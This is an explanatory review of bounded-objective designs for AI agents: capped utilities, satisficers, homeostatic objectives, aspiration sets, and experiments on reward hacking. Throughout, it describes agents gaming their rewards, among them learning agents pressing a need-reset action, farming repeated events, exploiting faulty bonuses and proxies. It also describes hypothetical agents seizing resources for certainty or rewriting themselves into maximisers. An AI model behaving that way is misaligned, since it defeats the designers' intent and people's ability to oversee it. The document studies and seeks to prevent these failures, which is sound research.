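A cap on the proxy is the simplest bounded objective. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an agent has to fill a cauldron, and its utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. More water adds nothing once the cauldron is full. But the agent still maximises its expected utility, and it can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full.

### Paying for the last fraction of certainty

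A cap on utility limits how much an agent can gain, but it doesn't limit how much the agent will spend on a small gain. Suppose a factory agent has a utility of 1 if it has made at least 1,000 items and 0 otherwise. It is 99 per cent sure of its count, so its expected utility is 0.99. A recount with a better scanner would make it 99.99 per cent sure and raise its expected utility to 0.9999. If its utility doesn't depend on the scanner's price, it will buy the scanner. It could then gain a little more by buying a second scanner, or by making 500 spare items in case of a miscount.

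Penalising resource use in the agent's measure would help. If each recount carried a penalty of 0.001, the agent would do the first, which would add 0.0099. It would then stop, because a second recount that made it 99.9999 per cent sure would add only 0.000099. However, it would still have no reason to conserve any resource the designer forgot to include in the penalty, for the same reason that a maximiser sacrifices goods its proxy omits.

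The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more dramatic version in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. His agent has to make a million paperclips. A sensible agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, because its senses could be wrong. It therefore keeps making paperclips, and might build an enormous computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed. Bostrom called this infrastructure profusion.

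Bostrom thought that a target range would not solve the problem. An upper limit gives the agent a reason not to make too many paperclips, but it can still gain by counting them more carefully. Another option is to let the agent stop once it is, say, 95 per cent sure of success. Bostrom replied that it might not reach 95 per cent in a way that people would find sensible. This objection is weaker than the first, because an agent with a capped utility does better by its own measure if it builds a computer to check its count, whereas an agent with a 95 per cent threshold is merely free to build one.

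*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests that short time horizons might also help. An agent whose score depends only on the number of paperclips at six o'clock today gains nothing from a computer that takes a year to build. The guide also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate. That may be true, but Bostrom's agent takes over resources only to make sure it gets its paperclips, not because it wants power for its own sake.

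One reader of the guide proposed telling the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader argued that an agent that can understand the first part should understand the rest. But a designer can define ten paperclips with a short list of measurements, and would need a far longer list to define "the world going on as usual".

### Whether a satisficer would become a maximiser

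Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers a satisficer that is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a set level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, it can stop, without counting any further, when it has a 90 per cent chance of having made ten.

The factory agent caps the value of each outcome before taking the average, while Armstrong's satisficer averages the uncapped values and then checks whether the result reaches a set level. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that the second method allows long shots, because a small chance of a very large value can raise the average to that level.

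| Option | Average number of paperclips | Average after capping each outcome at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10 million, otherwise none | 10 | 0.000009 |

Armstrong's satisficer accepts all three options, including the last, which almost always produces nothing. An agent that maximises the capped average chooses the first, but it will also use resources to make a nearly certain outcome slightly more likely.

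Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target level by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so having a maximiser around yields at least as much expected utility as having an otherwise identical satisficer. If working out a good plan is hard and rewriting itself is easy, the satisficer may as well become a maximiser and do the planning afterwards. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have found very good criteria for banning this kind of rewrite.

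A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer can reach its level only by rewriting itself. Sally is a satisficer with a level of 9 paperclips, and she goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can refuse them and get 10. She would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 to get 10, and so would expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

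She wouldn't have to do this if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it. She would plan to refuse the first prize. In this game that makes her act like a maximiser, but in an easier game several strategies would reach her level and she could choose any of them. An agent that caps each outcome at 9 has no reason to rewrite itself either. It regards 9 and 10 paperclips as equally good, so it expects 8.5 whatever it does.

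Except in cases like Sally's, Armstrong's argument proves less than his title suggests. If a satisficer can reach its level by staying as it is, becoming a maximiser is just one of several acceptable actions, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify how it chooses between them. The inequality shows only that the change is acceptable, not that the satisficer prefers it. Armstrong also made an exception for situations where others penalise maximisers. A reader added that a satisficer might avoid seizing power because people would resist, and modest requests would be more likely to succeed.

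A satisficer that is barred from modifying itself could still build a separate maximiser to do the work, and that machine might keep maximising long after the satisficer had reached its threshold. A designer who relies on satisficing for safety therefore has to control how the agent chooses among acceptable plans, including plans that create other agents.

### Objectives with an upper limit

The argument depends on more utility always being acceptable. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) describes agents that maximise some function f of expected utility, f(E(U)), and says they generally seem not to turn themselves into maximisers of U. For example, if U is the number of paperclips and f falls as E(U) moves away from 1,000 in either direction, a maximiser of U that made 100,000 paperclips would score very badly on f. Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*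 describes a "doubly-bounded satisficer" that also resists becoming a maximiser, at least directly, although he did not think the design was directly useful for anything.

An agent could get around an upper limit on the average by building the maximiser with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise doing nothing. It would then make 1,000 paperclips on average, which is exactly what f rewards. Any design that bounds only an expected total has this problem.

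Another reader of Armstrong's 2011 post objected that a satisficer with several goods wouldn't want to maximise one of them, because that could leave too little of another. Someone replied that the agent could satisfice a single utility, defined as the smallest margin by which any good exceeds its required level. This test is stricter than testing each good separately. In the care home, the coin toss between plans X and Y passes separate tests that require an average of at least 4 points of each good, but it fails the combined test because one good is 4 points short whichever way the coin lands.

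### Enough of one good before the next counts

Thresholded lexicographic ordering compares options on one good at a time instead of combining the goods. The designer ranks the goods by priority and sets a threshold for each one except the last. The agent compares its options on the first good, ignoring any amount above the threshold. If options tie, it compares them on the second good in the same way, and so on. If options are still tied when it reaches the last good, it chooses the one that provides the most of that good.

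Suppose the assistant puts company first, with a threshold of 4, and rest second. It rules out plan Y because only plans X and Z reach 4 points of company. Z has 4 points of rest and X has none, so the assistant picks Z. It doesn't need weights to make this choice, but it isn't a satisficer, because it would switch to any plan with enough company and more rest.

The designer has to choose an order for the goods instead of weights. With company first, the assistant picks a plan with 4 points of company and 7 of rest over one with 7 of company and 4 of rest. If rest came first with the same threshold, it would pick the other plan. The thresholds are also sharp, so the assistant would prefer a day with 4 points of company and no rest to one with 3.9 of company and 10 of rest, a choice few residents would welcome.

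Uncertainty makes the choice of where to apply the threshold more important. If the assistant caps company in each outcome and then averages, it will give up any amount of rest to raise the chance of enough company from 99 to 99.99 per cent. The certainty problem is therefore worse here than for an agent that adds up capped scores, because rest can't outweigh even a tiny gain in company. If the assistant applies the threshold to average company instead, it can stop seeking more once the average reaches 4, but it may accept a gamble that will probably provide too little company and has a small chance of providing a lot.

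The second version also violates the continuity axiom. The assistant prefers a day with 4 points of company and 10 of rest to one with 4 and 0, and prefers that to one with 3 and 10. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these days to beat the middle one. But any chance of the worst day brings average company below 4, so the assistant rejects every such gamble. The assistant therefore can't be maximising the expected value of a single number.

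### Penalties for too much and too little

A homeostatic objective sets a target for each good and penalises both shortfall and excess. The name comes from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady. In one simple version, the penalty is the sum of the squared distances from the targets, and the agent tries to minimise it.

With targets of 5 for company and rest, plans X and Y each have a penalty of 5² + 5² = 50, and plan Z has a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. A plan with 6 points of each also has a penalty of 2. An assistant with a cap of 5 would prefer that plan to Z, but the homeostatic assistant is indifferent between them. That indifference makes sense if a sixth hour of visitors would tire the resident as much as a missing hour would leave her lonely, but if she would enjoy the sixth hour, the objective misrepresents her preferences.

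An agent penalised by the squared distance from a target has a good reason not to fill the world with paperclips, since too many are as bad as too few. It still maximises, because it looks for the lowest expected penalty. This equals the squared distance between the average outcome and the target, plus the variance of the outcomes. If an assistant's target is 5 hours of company for a resident, who gets either 3 or 7 hours with equal probability, the average is right but the expected penalty is 4. The assistant could remove the penalty by locking the door against unplanned visitors.

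The designer could make the penalty zero anywhere between 3 and 7 hours, which would give the assistant no reason to lock the door in this case. It might still have a reason to guard against a rare eighth hour. The designer also has to decide how an hour too little company compares with an hour too little rest, because the assistant needs those weights whenever it can't meet both targets. The goods need topping up every day, so the task never ends and the assistant has a continuing reason to protect its ability to carry on.

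### Aspiration sets

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, propose an agent that doesn't maximise a total score. The user chooses several evaluation metrics, such as company and rest. Each action can change each metric, and a metric's total is the sum of its changes. The user also specifies an aspiration set, a region of acceptable expected totals with one dimension for each metric. The agent succeeds if its expected totals fall anywhere inside this set.

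The metrics don't have to be things that anyone wants more of. In one example, a shopper must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The set contains every pair of quantities that adds up to ten and costs at most ten euros in total. It specifies all the acceptable trade-offs without assigning a value to an apple or an orange.

The set has to be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable points is also acceptable. It also needs flat sides, so that a list of linear limits can describe it. For example, a square that allows 4 to 7 points each of company and rest is convex, but a set containing only plans X and Y is not, because it leaves out their average, 5 points of each.

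Dima and colleagues place their agent between two other designs that don't maximise. A decision transformer is a neural network that aims for an expected return equal to a number the user supplies, but a single number often isn't enough to describe a task. In active inference, the goal is a probability distribution over what the agent will observe, which Dima and colleagues think allows too wide a range of goals for many theoretical questions.

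With only one metric, the set is an interval. If its upper end is the highest total the agent could achieve, the agent starts out as a kind of satisficer. But the interval can shrink as the agent acts, and its upper end may fall below the highest total still available. From then on, the agent avoids maximising where an ordinary satisficer could still maximise.

The metrics can also record whether an event happens, in which case their expected totals are probabilities. A user could require at least a 95 per cent chance that the resident gets lunch and at most a 1 per cent chance that she falls. Once these requirements are met, the agent has no reason to seek more certainty. For example, a factory agent that needs a 95 to 100 per cent chance of having made 1,000 items has already succeeded when it is 99 per cent sure.

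An agent with a target range for its success rate may still become a maximiser if the range includes 100 per cent. If the upper end were lowered to 99 per cent, the agent would have to skip some easy tasks. On a task where ordinary work succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, it would have to skip the job about one time in a hundred to bring its average down into the range.

### How the agent keeps its aspiration within reach

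A user could ask for more than the agent can deliver, so the agent must first know which expected totals are possible. Dima and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete model of a finite world, including the probability of each result of each action, and that it can never return to a situation it has left. Including the time in the description of each situation guarantees the last condition. The agent can then work backwards from the end of the task.

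The set of achievable totals may have a complicated shape with many corners, so the agent approximates it using one more reference policy than there are metrics. With two metrics, the expected totals of the three reference policies are the corners of a triangle, and the agent can achieve any point inside it by choosing among the policies at random with suitable probabilities. If the triangle overlaps the aspiration set, the agent can meet its aspiration. Whenever the user's request is possible, some set of reference policies that never randomise has this overlap.

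To find the reference policies, the agent picks a point that is acceptable and achievable. It computes a policy whose totals lie roughly in some chosen direction from that point, then looks for others in directions it hasn't yet covered, until the policies' totals surround the point. The reference policies may be extreme, such as filling the whole day with visitors, but the agent uses them to mark the limits of what it can do and doesn't have to follow any of them.

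At each step of the task, the agent gives each possible action its own aspiration set and chooses probabilities for the actions so that the average of these sets lies inside the current one. It then acts, sees the result and works out a set for its new situation by shifting the old set to the matching place in the new triangle and shrinking it if it doesn't fit. Because each new set is achievable and the sets average out correctly, the expected totals for the whole task match what the user wanted.

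To choose the probabilities, the agent first picks any available action as a candidate. It then picks one candidate in the direction of each corner of the triangle to balance out the first. Finally, it gives the first candidate the highest probability that keeps the average inside the current set.

### A day in two halves

Suppose the care-home assistant plans a morning and an afternoon, and can arrange a visit, a nap or television in each. Visitors turn up three times in four and provide 8 points of company when they do, so a visit provides 6 points on average. A nap provides 6 points of rest, and television provides neither company nor rest. The aspiration set allows averages of 3 to 5 points of each good.

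The three reference policies are two visits, two naps and two sessions of television. Their expected totals of company and rest are (12, 0), (0, 12) and (0, 0). The centre of the aspiration set, (4, 4), lies inside the triangle these points form. To keep the arithmetic short, the assistant shrinks its aspiration to that point immediately, which the method allows.

The assistant freely picks a visit as its first candidate for the morning. After a visit, the day's average company can't be below 6, so (4, 4) is out of reach. The assistant moves its target towards (8, 2), the middle of what remains possible, and stops at the first achievable point, (6, 3). The same step gives (3, 6) for a nap, moving towards (0, 12), and (3, 3) for television, moving towards (0, 0). The candidate for the remaining corner is another visit, which the assistant gives no probability. It chooses each of the other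 three with probability one third, which brings the average back to (4, 4).

| Morning | Chance | Target for the day | Left for the afternoon | Afternoon choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 1/3 | (6, 3) | (0, 3) | Nap or television, equally likely |
| Nap | 1/3 | (3, 6) | (3, 0) | Visit or television, equally likely |
| Television | 1/3 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | Visit or nap, equally likely |

Over many days the resident averages exactly 4 points of each good. But she gets both on only a quarter of days, and neither on one day in twelve. The assistant also doesn't make up for a cancelled visit. After arranging one in the morning, it aims for (0, 3) in the afternoon whether or not anybody came, because the average already includes the possibility of cancellation.

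Suppose the assistant can also hold a tea party, which gives 3 points of company and 3 of rest. If it freely picks this for the morning, it can still achieve (4, 4) without moving the target, so it can hold the tea party with certainty. The afternoon then needs to provide an average of (1, 1), which the assistant can achieve by holding another tea party one time in three and choosing television otherwise. The averages are the same as before, but the resident now gets at least 3 points of each good every day.

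### What to do with the remaining freedom

Both plans for the day fulfil the aspiration, so the assistant needs another way to choose between them. Dima and colleagues suggest several. The assistant could prefer actions that make the totals vary less, which favours the tea party. It could also stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from observing people, using KL divergence to measure the distance.

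They also propose a criterion called disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. It equals the largest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, that any policy could produce from a given situation. If the agent has one choice left between 4 actions with different, certain results, its disordering potential is ln 4, or about 1.4. With 400 such actions, it is about 6. An assistant that avoided high values would therefore have a reason not to collect the keys to every room, even if nobody had forbidden it.

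Strictly minimising a safety score would bring back the risks of optimising a flawed measure. Dima and colleagues instead make each action a candidate with a probability proportional to e<sup>−βg</sup>, where g is the action's score and β controls how strongly the scores count. Actions with higher, and so worse, scores are less likely to become candidates. With β = 1, an action that leads to the situation with 400 choices is a hundred times less likely to become a candidate than an otherwise similar one that leads to the situation with 4. With β = 0.5, it is ten times less likely. They think some randomness is useful in itself, since a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

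The safety criteria matter because the aspiration itself rules out very little extreme behaviour. An assistant that has to keep a room at an average of 21 degrees could heat it to 31 on half the days and cool it to 11 on the others. It could also run a maximiser on rare occasions and do nothing the rest of the time. A designer can add limits on variance or on particular events, but has to think of them first. The theorem guarantees that the expected totals are right, but the safety criteria are heuristics that Dima and colleagues haven't proved safe.

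### The cost of computing a plan

The computation needed before the task begins grows in proportion to the number of combinations of situation, action and result. This is manageable for a small model, but a realistic model of a care home could have more situations than any computer could list. During the task, the time for each decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and, if the aspiration set has the simplest possible shape, at most with the fourth power of the number of metrics. It doesn't depend on the number of situations. Going from two metrics to four could therefore make each decision take sixteen times as long.

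Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long the search for reference policies takes, but in their numerical tests on random worlds, the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of metrics. If the policies' totals lay in completely random directions, the search would take an average of 2d + 1 attempts for d metrics, or five for the two metrics company and rest. An earlier method based on reinforcement learning may need a hundred times as many rounds of learning to make its error ten times smaller. If the proportional growth holds in general, the new method could need much less computation.

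It could also use learning to estimate the reference policies when the agent has no complete model. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest this can work.

### Setting the levels

With all these designs, somebody has to decide how much is enough. Aspiration sets give the same guarantee whether the user measures company in minutes or hours, but the user still has to choose the limits, and a resident, her family and the care home's manager might choose different ones. Dima and colleagues also suggest that a higher-level planner could set aspirations for subtasks, even if the planner's overall goal is to maximise something. The assistant would then be bounded only until the planner raised those aspirations.

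The levels may also be impossible to reach together. In the two-part day, average company and rest can't add up to more than 12, so if the aspiration is 8 points of each, the algorithm has no achievable point in the aspiration set to start from. A designer could make the assistant lower both levels equally, as in Simon's model of falling aspirations, which would give (6, 6). A lexicographic rule with company first would give (8, 4). Choosing the point with the smallest squared distance from the targets also gives (6, 6), but if shortfalls in company count double, the answer is about (6.7, 5.3). In each case the designer has to decide which good matters more, which setting separate levels seemed to avoid.

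The guarantee for aspiration sets also depends on a correct model of the world. Suppose visitors actually turn up half the time instead of three times in four. A visit is then worth 4 points on average instead of 6. The first plan for the day, which arranges two visits every three days, provides only about 2.7 points of company, below the minimum of 3. Since the assistant doesn't adjust its afternoon target when visitors cancel, it will keep missing the minimum until somebody corrects the model. Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent with an imperfect model could use some of its freedom to explore and learn, but the guarantee doesn't cover the errors it makes in the meantime.

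## Experiments with simulated agents

The guarantee for aspiration sets covers an agent that plans with a correct model of the world. An agent that learns by trial and error may never find the behaviour that its objective rewards most. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested learning agents with a reward that has a provable upper limit. Most agents learned their task with this reward, but nearly all failed once they could reset the quantities the reward depends on.

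### A capped reward with a reset button

Metoyer used two simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a 7 by 7 patch of cells and earns between 0.1 and 1 for completing the task, with more for finishing sooner.

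The agent also has three "needs", each a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and rises slightly at every step. Seeing a new view lowers one need, picking up the key lowers another, and opening the door lowers the third. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive fell, so it is negative if the drive rose. This is a homeostatic design with a target of zero for each need.

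Over one attempt at the task, these rewards and penalties add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, which is at most 0.75. Metoyer then gave some agents an action that resets all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earns the full 0.75. If the needs then climb to 0.1 each, the agent loses 0.03 as they rise and regains 0.03 by using the action again, so repeating it gains nothing overall.

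Metoyer trained 20 agents in each setting with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The settings differed in how fast the needs grew and in whether PPO normalised its learning signals (rescaled them within each batch of experience). An agent counted as solving the task if it succeeded in at least 90 per cent of its attempts near the end of training.

| Task | Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
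|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

### Solving the task would have paid more

A better maximiser of the agents' reward would have solved the task. An attempt that fails can earn at most 0.75 in total, and Metoyer found a solution worth more than that in each of 200 layouts of both tasks. In the best solutions, the agent presses the reset once or twice and then finishes the task, earning a total of at least 1.46 after discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on the same layouts, they earned about 0.7.

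Metoyer did this calculation after the experiments, and it assumes an agent that can see the whole layout. The trained agents saw only their 7-by-7 patch, so their best possible performance may be lower. But the agents without a reset had the same limited view, and most of them solved the task.

Metoyer describes the failure as wireheading, in which an agent gets reward by tampering with its own reward channel. But the agents' behaviour was closer to random than to pressing the reset button over and over. An agent choosing evenly among its seven actions would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. In DoorKey, the trained agents pressed it on 6 or 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 27 or 19 per cent when needs grew faster. The agents picked up the key in at least 73 per cent of attempts but opened the door in no more than 17 per cent. Metoyer also offers a safer summary,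 that PPO fails to learn the task.

One possible explanation is that frequent small rewards from pressing the reset make it harder for the agent to learn from its occasional successes at reaching the goal. Even a random agent presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which should keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75, but it rarely reaches the goal. Half the DoorKey agents had reached the goal early, by about step 27,000 of 2 million. Metoyer has not tested this explanation.

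The cap left no incentive to abandon the task, as its designers would want. But an agent that learns poorly may still behave unsafely, even if the optimum of its objective is safe. The factory agent that keeps buying scanners has almost the opposite problem, because it pursues a capped objective too thoroughly.

### Charging for the reset

The resettable satiation reward was worse than no satiation reward. In DoorKey with normalisation, 11 of 20 agents solved the task with the task reward alone. All 20 solved it when the satiation reward was added, but only 1 did when that reward could reset. Without normalisation, no agent learned DoorKey from the task reward alone, so the resettable reward could not have lowered the number.

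Metoyer then charged the agents for each press, with needs growing by 1/160 per step.

| Cost per press | Solved DoorKey | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In a smaller version of the task, the best policy stops pressing the reset once the penalty for each press exceeds about 0.011. The trained agents recovered at some penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, but Metoyer tested no values within that range. A modest penalty therefore works in this case, if the designer knows which action is the reset. Seven of the 20 agents with a penalty of 0.1 still pressed it at least once per attempt, but they all solved the task.

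### Nine predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of four rounds of experiments and later grouped them into 23 hypotheses. The results supported 14 of them. Several of the other nine concern "farming", in which an agent repeats an event for its reward, such as by dropping a key and picking it up again.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula based on need growth, discounting and reward size predicts how many agents farm | A change in discounting that should have cut farming to at most 2 agents in 10 left it at 7 |
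| Agents don't farm if each event pays only once | The rule for spotting farmers flagged all 10 agents, because it also caught agents that merely let the time run out |
| Farming takes hold before agents find the goal | Starting agents in the goal's room early in training made no difference: 10 of 20 farmed, against 9 of 20 |
| Larger satiation rewards cause more farming, and normalisation removes this effect | Without normalisation, no agent farmed at any reward size |
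| Needs that refill make agents learn faster | Agents first solved the task after a median of 312,000 steps with refilling needs and 283,000 without |
| Normalisation makes agents press the reset more | Every agent passed the threshold for frequent pressing, with or without normalisation |
| At a cost of 0.1, agents keep pressing and fail the task | All 20 solved it |
| Agents also farm in KeyCorridor | None was still farming at the end of training |
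| Agents partly learn DoorKey and then lose it to the reset | Only 7 of the 77 agents that reached the goal and later failed had partly learned the task |

Farming did occur in DoorKey when there was no reset and normalisation was on. The number of agents that farmed rose from 0 of 20 at a growth rate of 1/160 to 18 of 20 at 1/30. Farming was a poor strategy because it relieved one need while the other two stayed close to their maximum. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20, the agents that farmed lost more than 1 point of satiation reward per attempt.

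Metoyer's formula and the account of farming as a learning trap both predicted the results poorly, which counts against a general theory of when agents exploit bounded rewards. The main finding is better supported, because the reset ruined performance in both tasks and in every setting. But Metoyer used one algorithm with nearly the same configuration throughout. Nobody has checked whether the result depends on the parameter that encourages PPO to keep its choices random, which matters because the failing agents behaved almost randomly. From the third round on, Metoyer recorded a digital fingerprint of each set of predictions, but readers cannot verify the dates.

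### Satisficing with an attainable level

A satisficer that learns needs a rule for what to do before it has found anything good enough. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) analyses such a rule for a slot machine whose arms pay either 1 or nothing. The agent subtracts its aspiration level from each arm's average payout so far, multiplies the result by the number of times it has pulled that arm, and pulls the arm with the highest score.

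Suppose arm A has averaged 0.4 over seven pulls and arm B has averaged 0.6 over two. With a level of 0.7, both arms fall short. A scores 7 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −2.1 and B scores 2 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.2, so the agent tries B, which it knows less about. With a level of 0.3, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.6, so the agent stays with the arm it knows better, although B has the higher average.

If at least one arm's true average is above the level, the agent eventually pulls only such arms. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also show that if the level is midway between the best and second-best averages, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the agent plays. Their formula gives a limit of about 50 rewards for two arms that give a reward 51 and 49 per cent of the time, and about 500 for 50.1 and 49.9 per cent. They say the proof uses approximations and the limit may not be exact, but regret stayed below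 it in their simulations with two and ten arms.

Without prior information about the payouts, an agent's regret must grow at least logarithmically. The satisficer avoids this only because it is given a level that just one arm can reach, so it is in effect a maximiser with prior information. In a test with 100 arms, it beat a standard algorithm that lacked this information. It also beat one that knew the gap between the two best arms, which is a fairer comparison.

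### When no option is good enough

In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) study the same rule when no option can reach the level. They ran 1,000 simulations with eight arms, each with a payout probability drawn at random between 0 and 1, and set the level at 1. No arm pays every time, so the agent never found one that was good enough. It kept exploring, and its regret grew linearly.

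With a level of 1, an arm's score is minus the number of times it has failed to give a reward, so the agent always pulls the arm with the fewest failures. Suppose one arm gives a reward nine times in ten and another five times in ten. On average, the agent pulls the first arm ten times for each failure and the second arm twice. It therefore pulls the worse arm a sixth of the time for as long as it plays, and each of those pulls loses it 0.4 of a reward on average.

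The rule also makes the agent return to arms it has abandoned. Shinriki and colleagues show that the rule is equivalent to estimating each arm's value as a weighted average of the aspiration level and the arm's average observed payout, with the payout weighted by the arm's share of all pulls. Suppose the aspiration level is 0.6 and an arm has averaged 0.2 over 50 of the first 100 pulls, so its estimate is 0.4. After 900 more pulls of other arms, its share has fallen to 5 per cent and its estimate has risen to 0.58, though the agent has learned nothing new about it. If every other arm has a lower estimate by then, the agent will try it again.

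Simon proposed lowering the level when satisfactory options are hard to find. Shinriki and colleagues tested a version that lowers the level towards the best average seen so far as evidence against the other arms builds up. It produced less regret than a fixed level of 1 and did better than SAT-UCB+, another satisficing algorithm. The earlier proof of finite regret doesn't cover a changing level, so only simulations support the improvement.

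Both papers use ordinary regret rather than thresholded regret, so their results are evidence about satisficing as a way to find the best arm, not about whether an agent may knowingly choose a worse one.

### Staying close to a reference policy

The other main group of experiments concerns faulty proxies. Carey's 2019 paper on quantilizers included an early test of whether they reduce specification gaming (also called reward hacking). Carey altered three standard environments (a car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and a video pinball game) so that the proxy differed from the true reward. Quantilizers outperformed the alternatives in all three. Later methods also keep an agent close to trusted behaviour, but they penalise departures from it, whereas a quantilizer uses a cut-off.

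Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed one such penalty in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, across the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that produces less true reward than the reference policy does. In the care home, if the staff never plan a day in the corridor, a high correlation on the days they usually plan is no evidence that the proxy would match the true reward on such a day.

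Laidlaw and colleagues' method subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward. The penalty depends on the χ² divergence between how often the agent takes each action in each situation and how often the reference policy does. It is also proportional to √(1 − r²), so it is about twice as strong for a correlation of r = 0.4 as for r = 0.9. They reported that, in four realistic settings, this reduced reward hacking more than the usual KL penalty on actions did.

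Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach. Their agent considers every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and chooses the policy with the best worst case. If g is the policy's gain on the proxy over the reference policy, in standard deviations, its gain in true reward is at least

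r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

Suppose a policy gains 1 on the proxy and has a χ² divergence of 2 from the reference policy. If the proxy's correlation with the true objective is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.46. If the correlation is 0.4, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.52, so the agent should stay closer to the reference policy. The guarantee holds only if everything the agent does is something the reference policy sometimes does.

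Liu and colleagues compared the new method with Laidlaw and colleagues' method in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and tomato watering, and in the training of a language model. They trained each kind of agent five times in each environment. The traffic proxy rewards speed, while the true reward counts commuting time, and the pandemic proxy leaves out political costs. The new method had better worst-case results and achieved a competitive true reward.

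A method that optimises the worst case would be expected to have better worst-case results. In a fairer test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic simulations. The new method had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of correlations, but its advantage shrank as the correlation fell. The original method improved when it was given the same more accurate estimate of how far the agent had strayed, so part of the new method's improvement over it came from that estimate.

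The worst-case figures leave out runs in which an agent did something the reference policy never did. Liu and colleagues report how often this happened, but an undetected exploit is most likely to involve such behaviour. A designer also has to choose r without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues picked the value with the best worst-case result, while Laidlaw and colleagues picked the one with the best true reward, which nobody could do in practice.

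### Screening what the agent learns from

An agent that must stay near a reference policy can't improve on it much. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) avoid this limit by controlling which experiences the agent learns from. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies by the agent's current estimate of value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

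In one of Opryshko and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent should move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a bonus of 5. An ordinary agent learns to collect the bonus repeatedly, which pushes the box down. The new method predicts that learning from the bonus would reduce the box's upward movement, which the agent already values, so it rejects the bonus. When they changed the layout so that collecting the bonus didn't interfere with moving the box, the method accepted the bonus.

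The experiments tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each. Agents using the method performed comparably on the true reward to agents trained directly on it, while ordinary agents exploited the faulty reward. In the robot tasks, the method also did much better than an agent that stopped learning after its initial training, so it didn't avoid exploiting the faulty reward merely by failing to learn.

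The method still maximises, and it depends on the agent having sound values to begin with. Opryshko and colleagues supplied these by first training the agent on experience without any exploits. In the grid worlds, they removed the exploit from the environment, which requires knowing what it is. In the robot tasks, random behaviour was enough because it seldom triggered the faulty bonus. In a tomato-watering task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, they also gave the method a model of the world that the bucket did not affect, to score the two copies.

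### What small environments can show about capable agents

In a small environment, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Metoyer trained DoorKey agents from the same random seeds with and without the reset, so the reset must have caused the collapse. Researchers can also calculate the reward the best policy would get, so they can tell whether a failure comes from the objective or the learner. Neither is usually possible for a system in a real care home, where nobody has written down the true reward.

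These experiments are much weaker evidence about agents that plan well. Such an agent might press Metoyer's reset once and then solve the task, as the best policy does. Greater capability could therefore remove that failure, but it may make things worse when the proxy is faulty. Metoyer cites a study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour.

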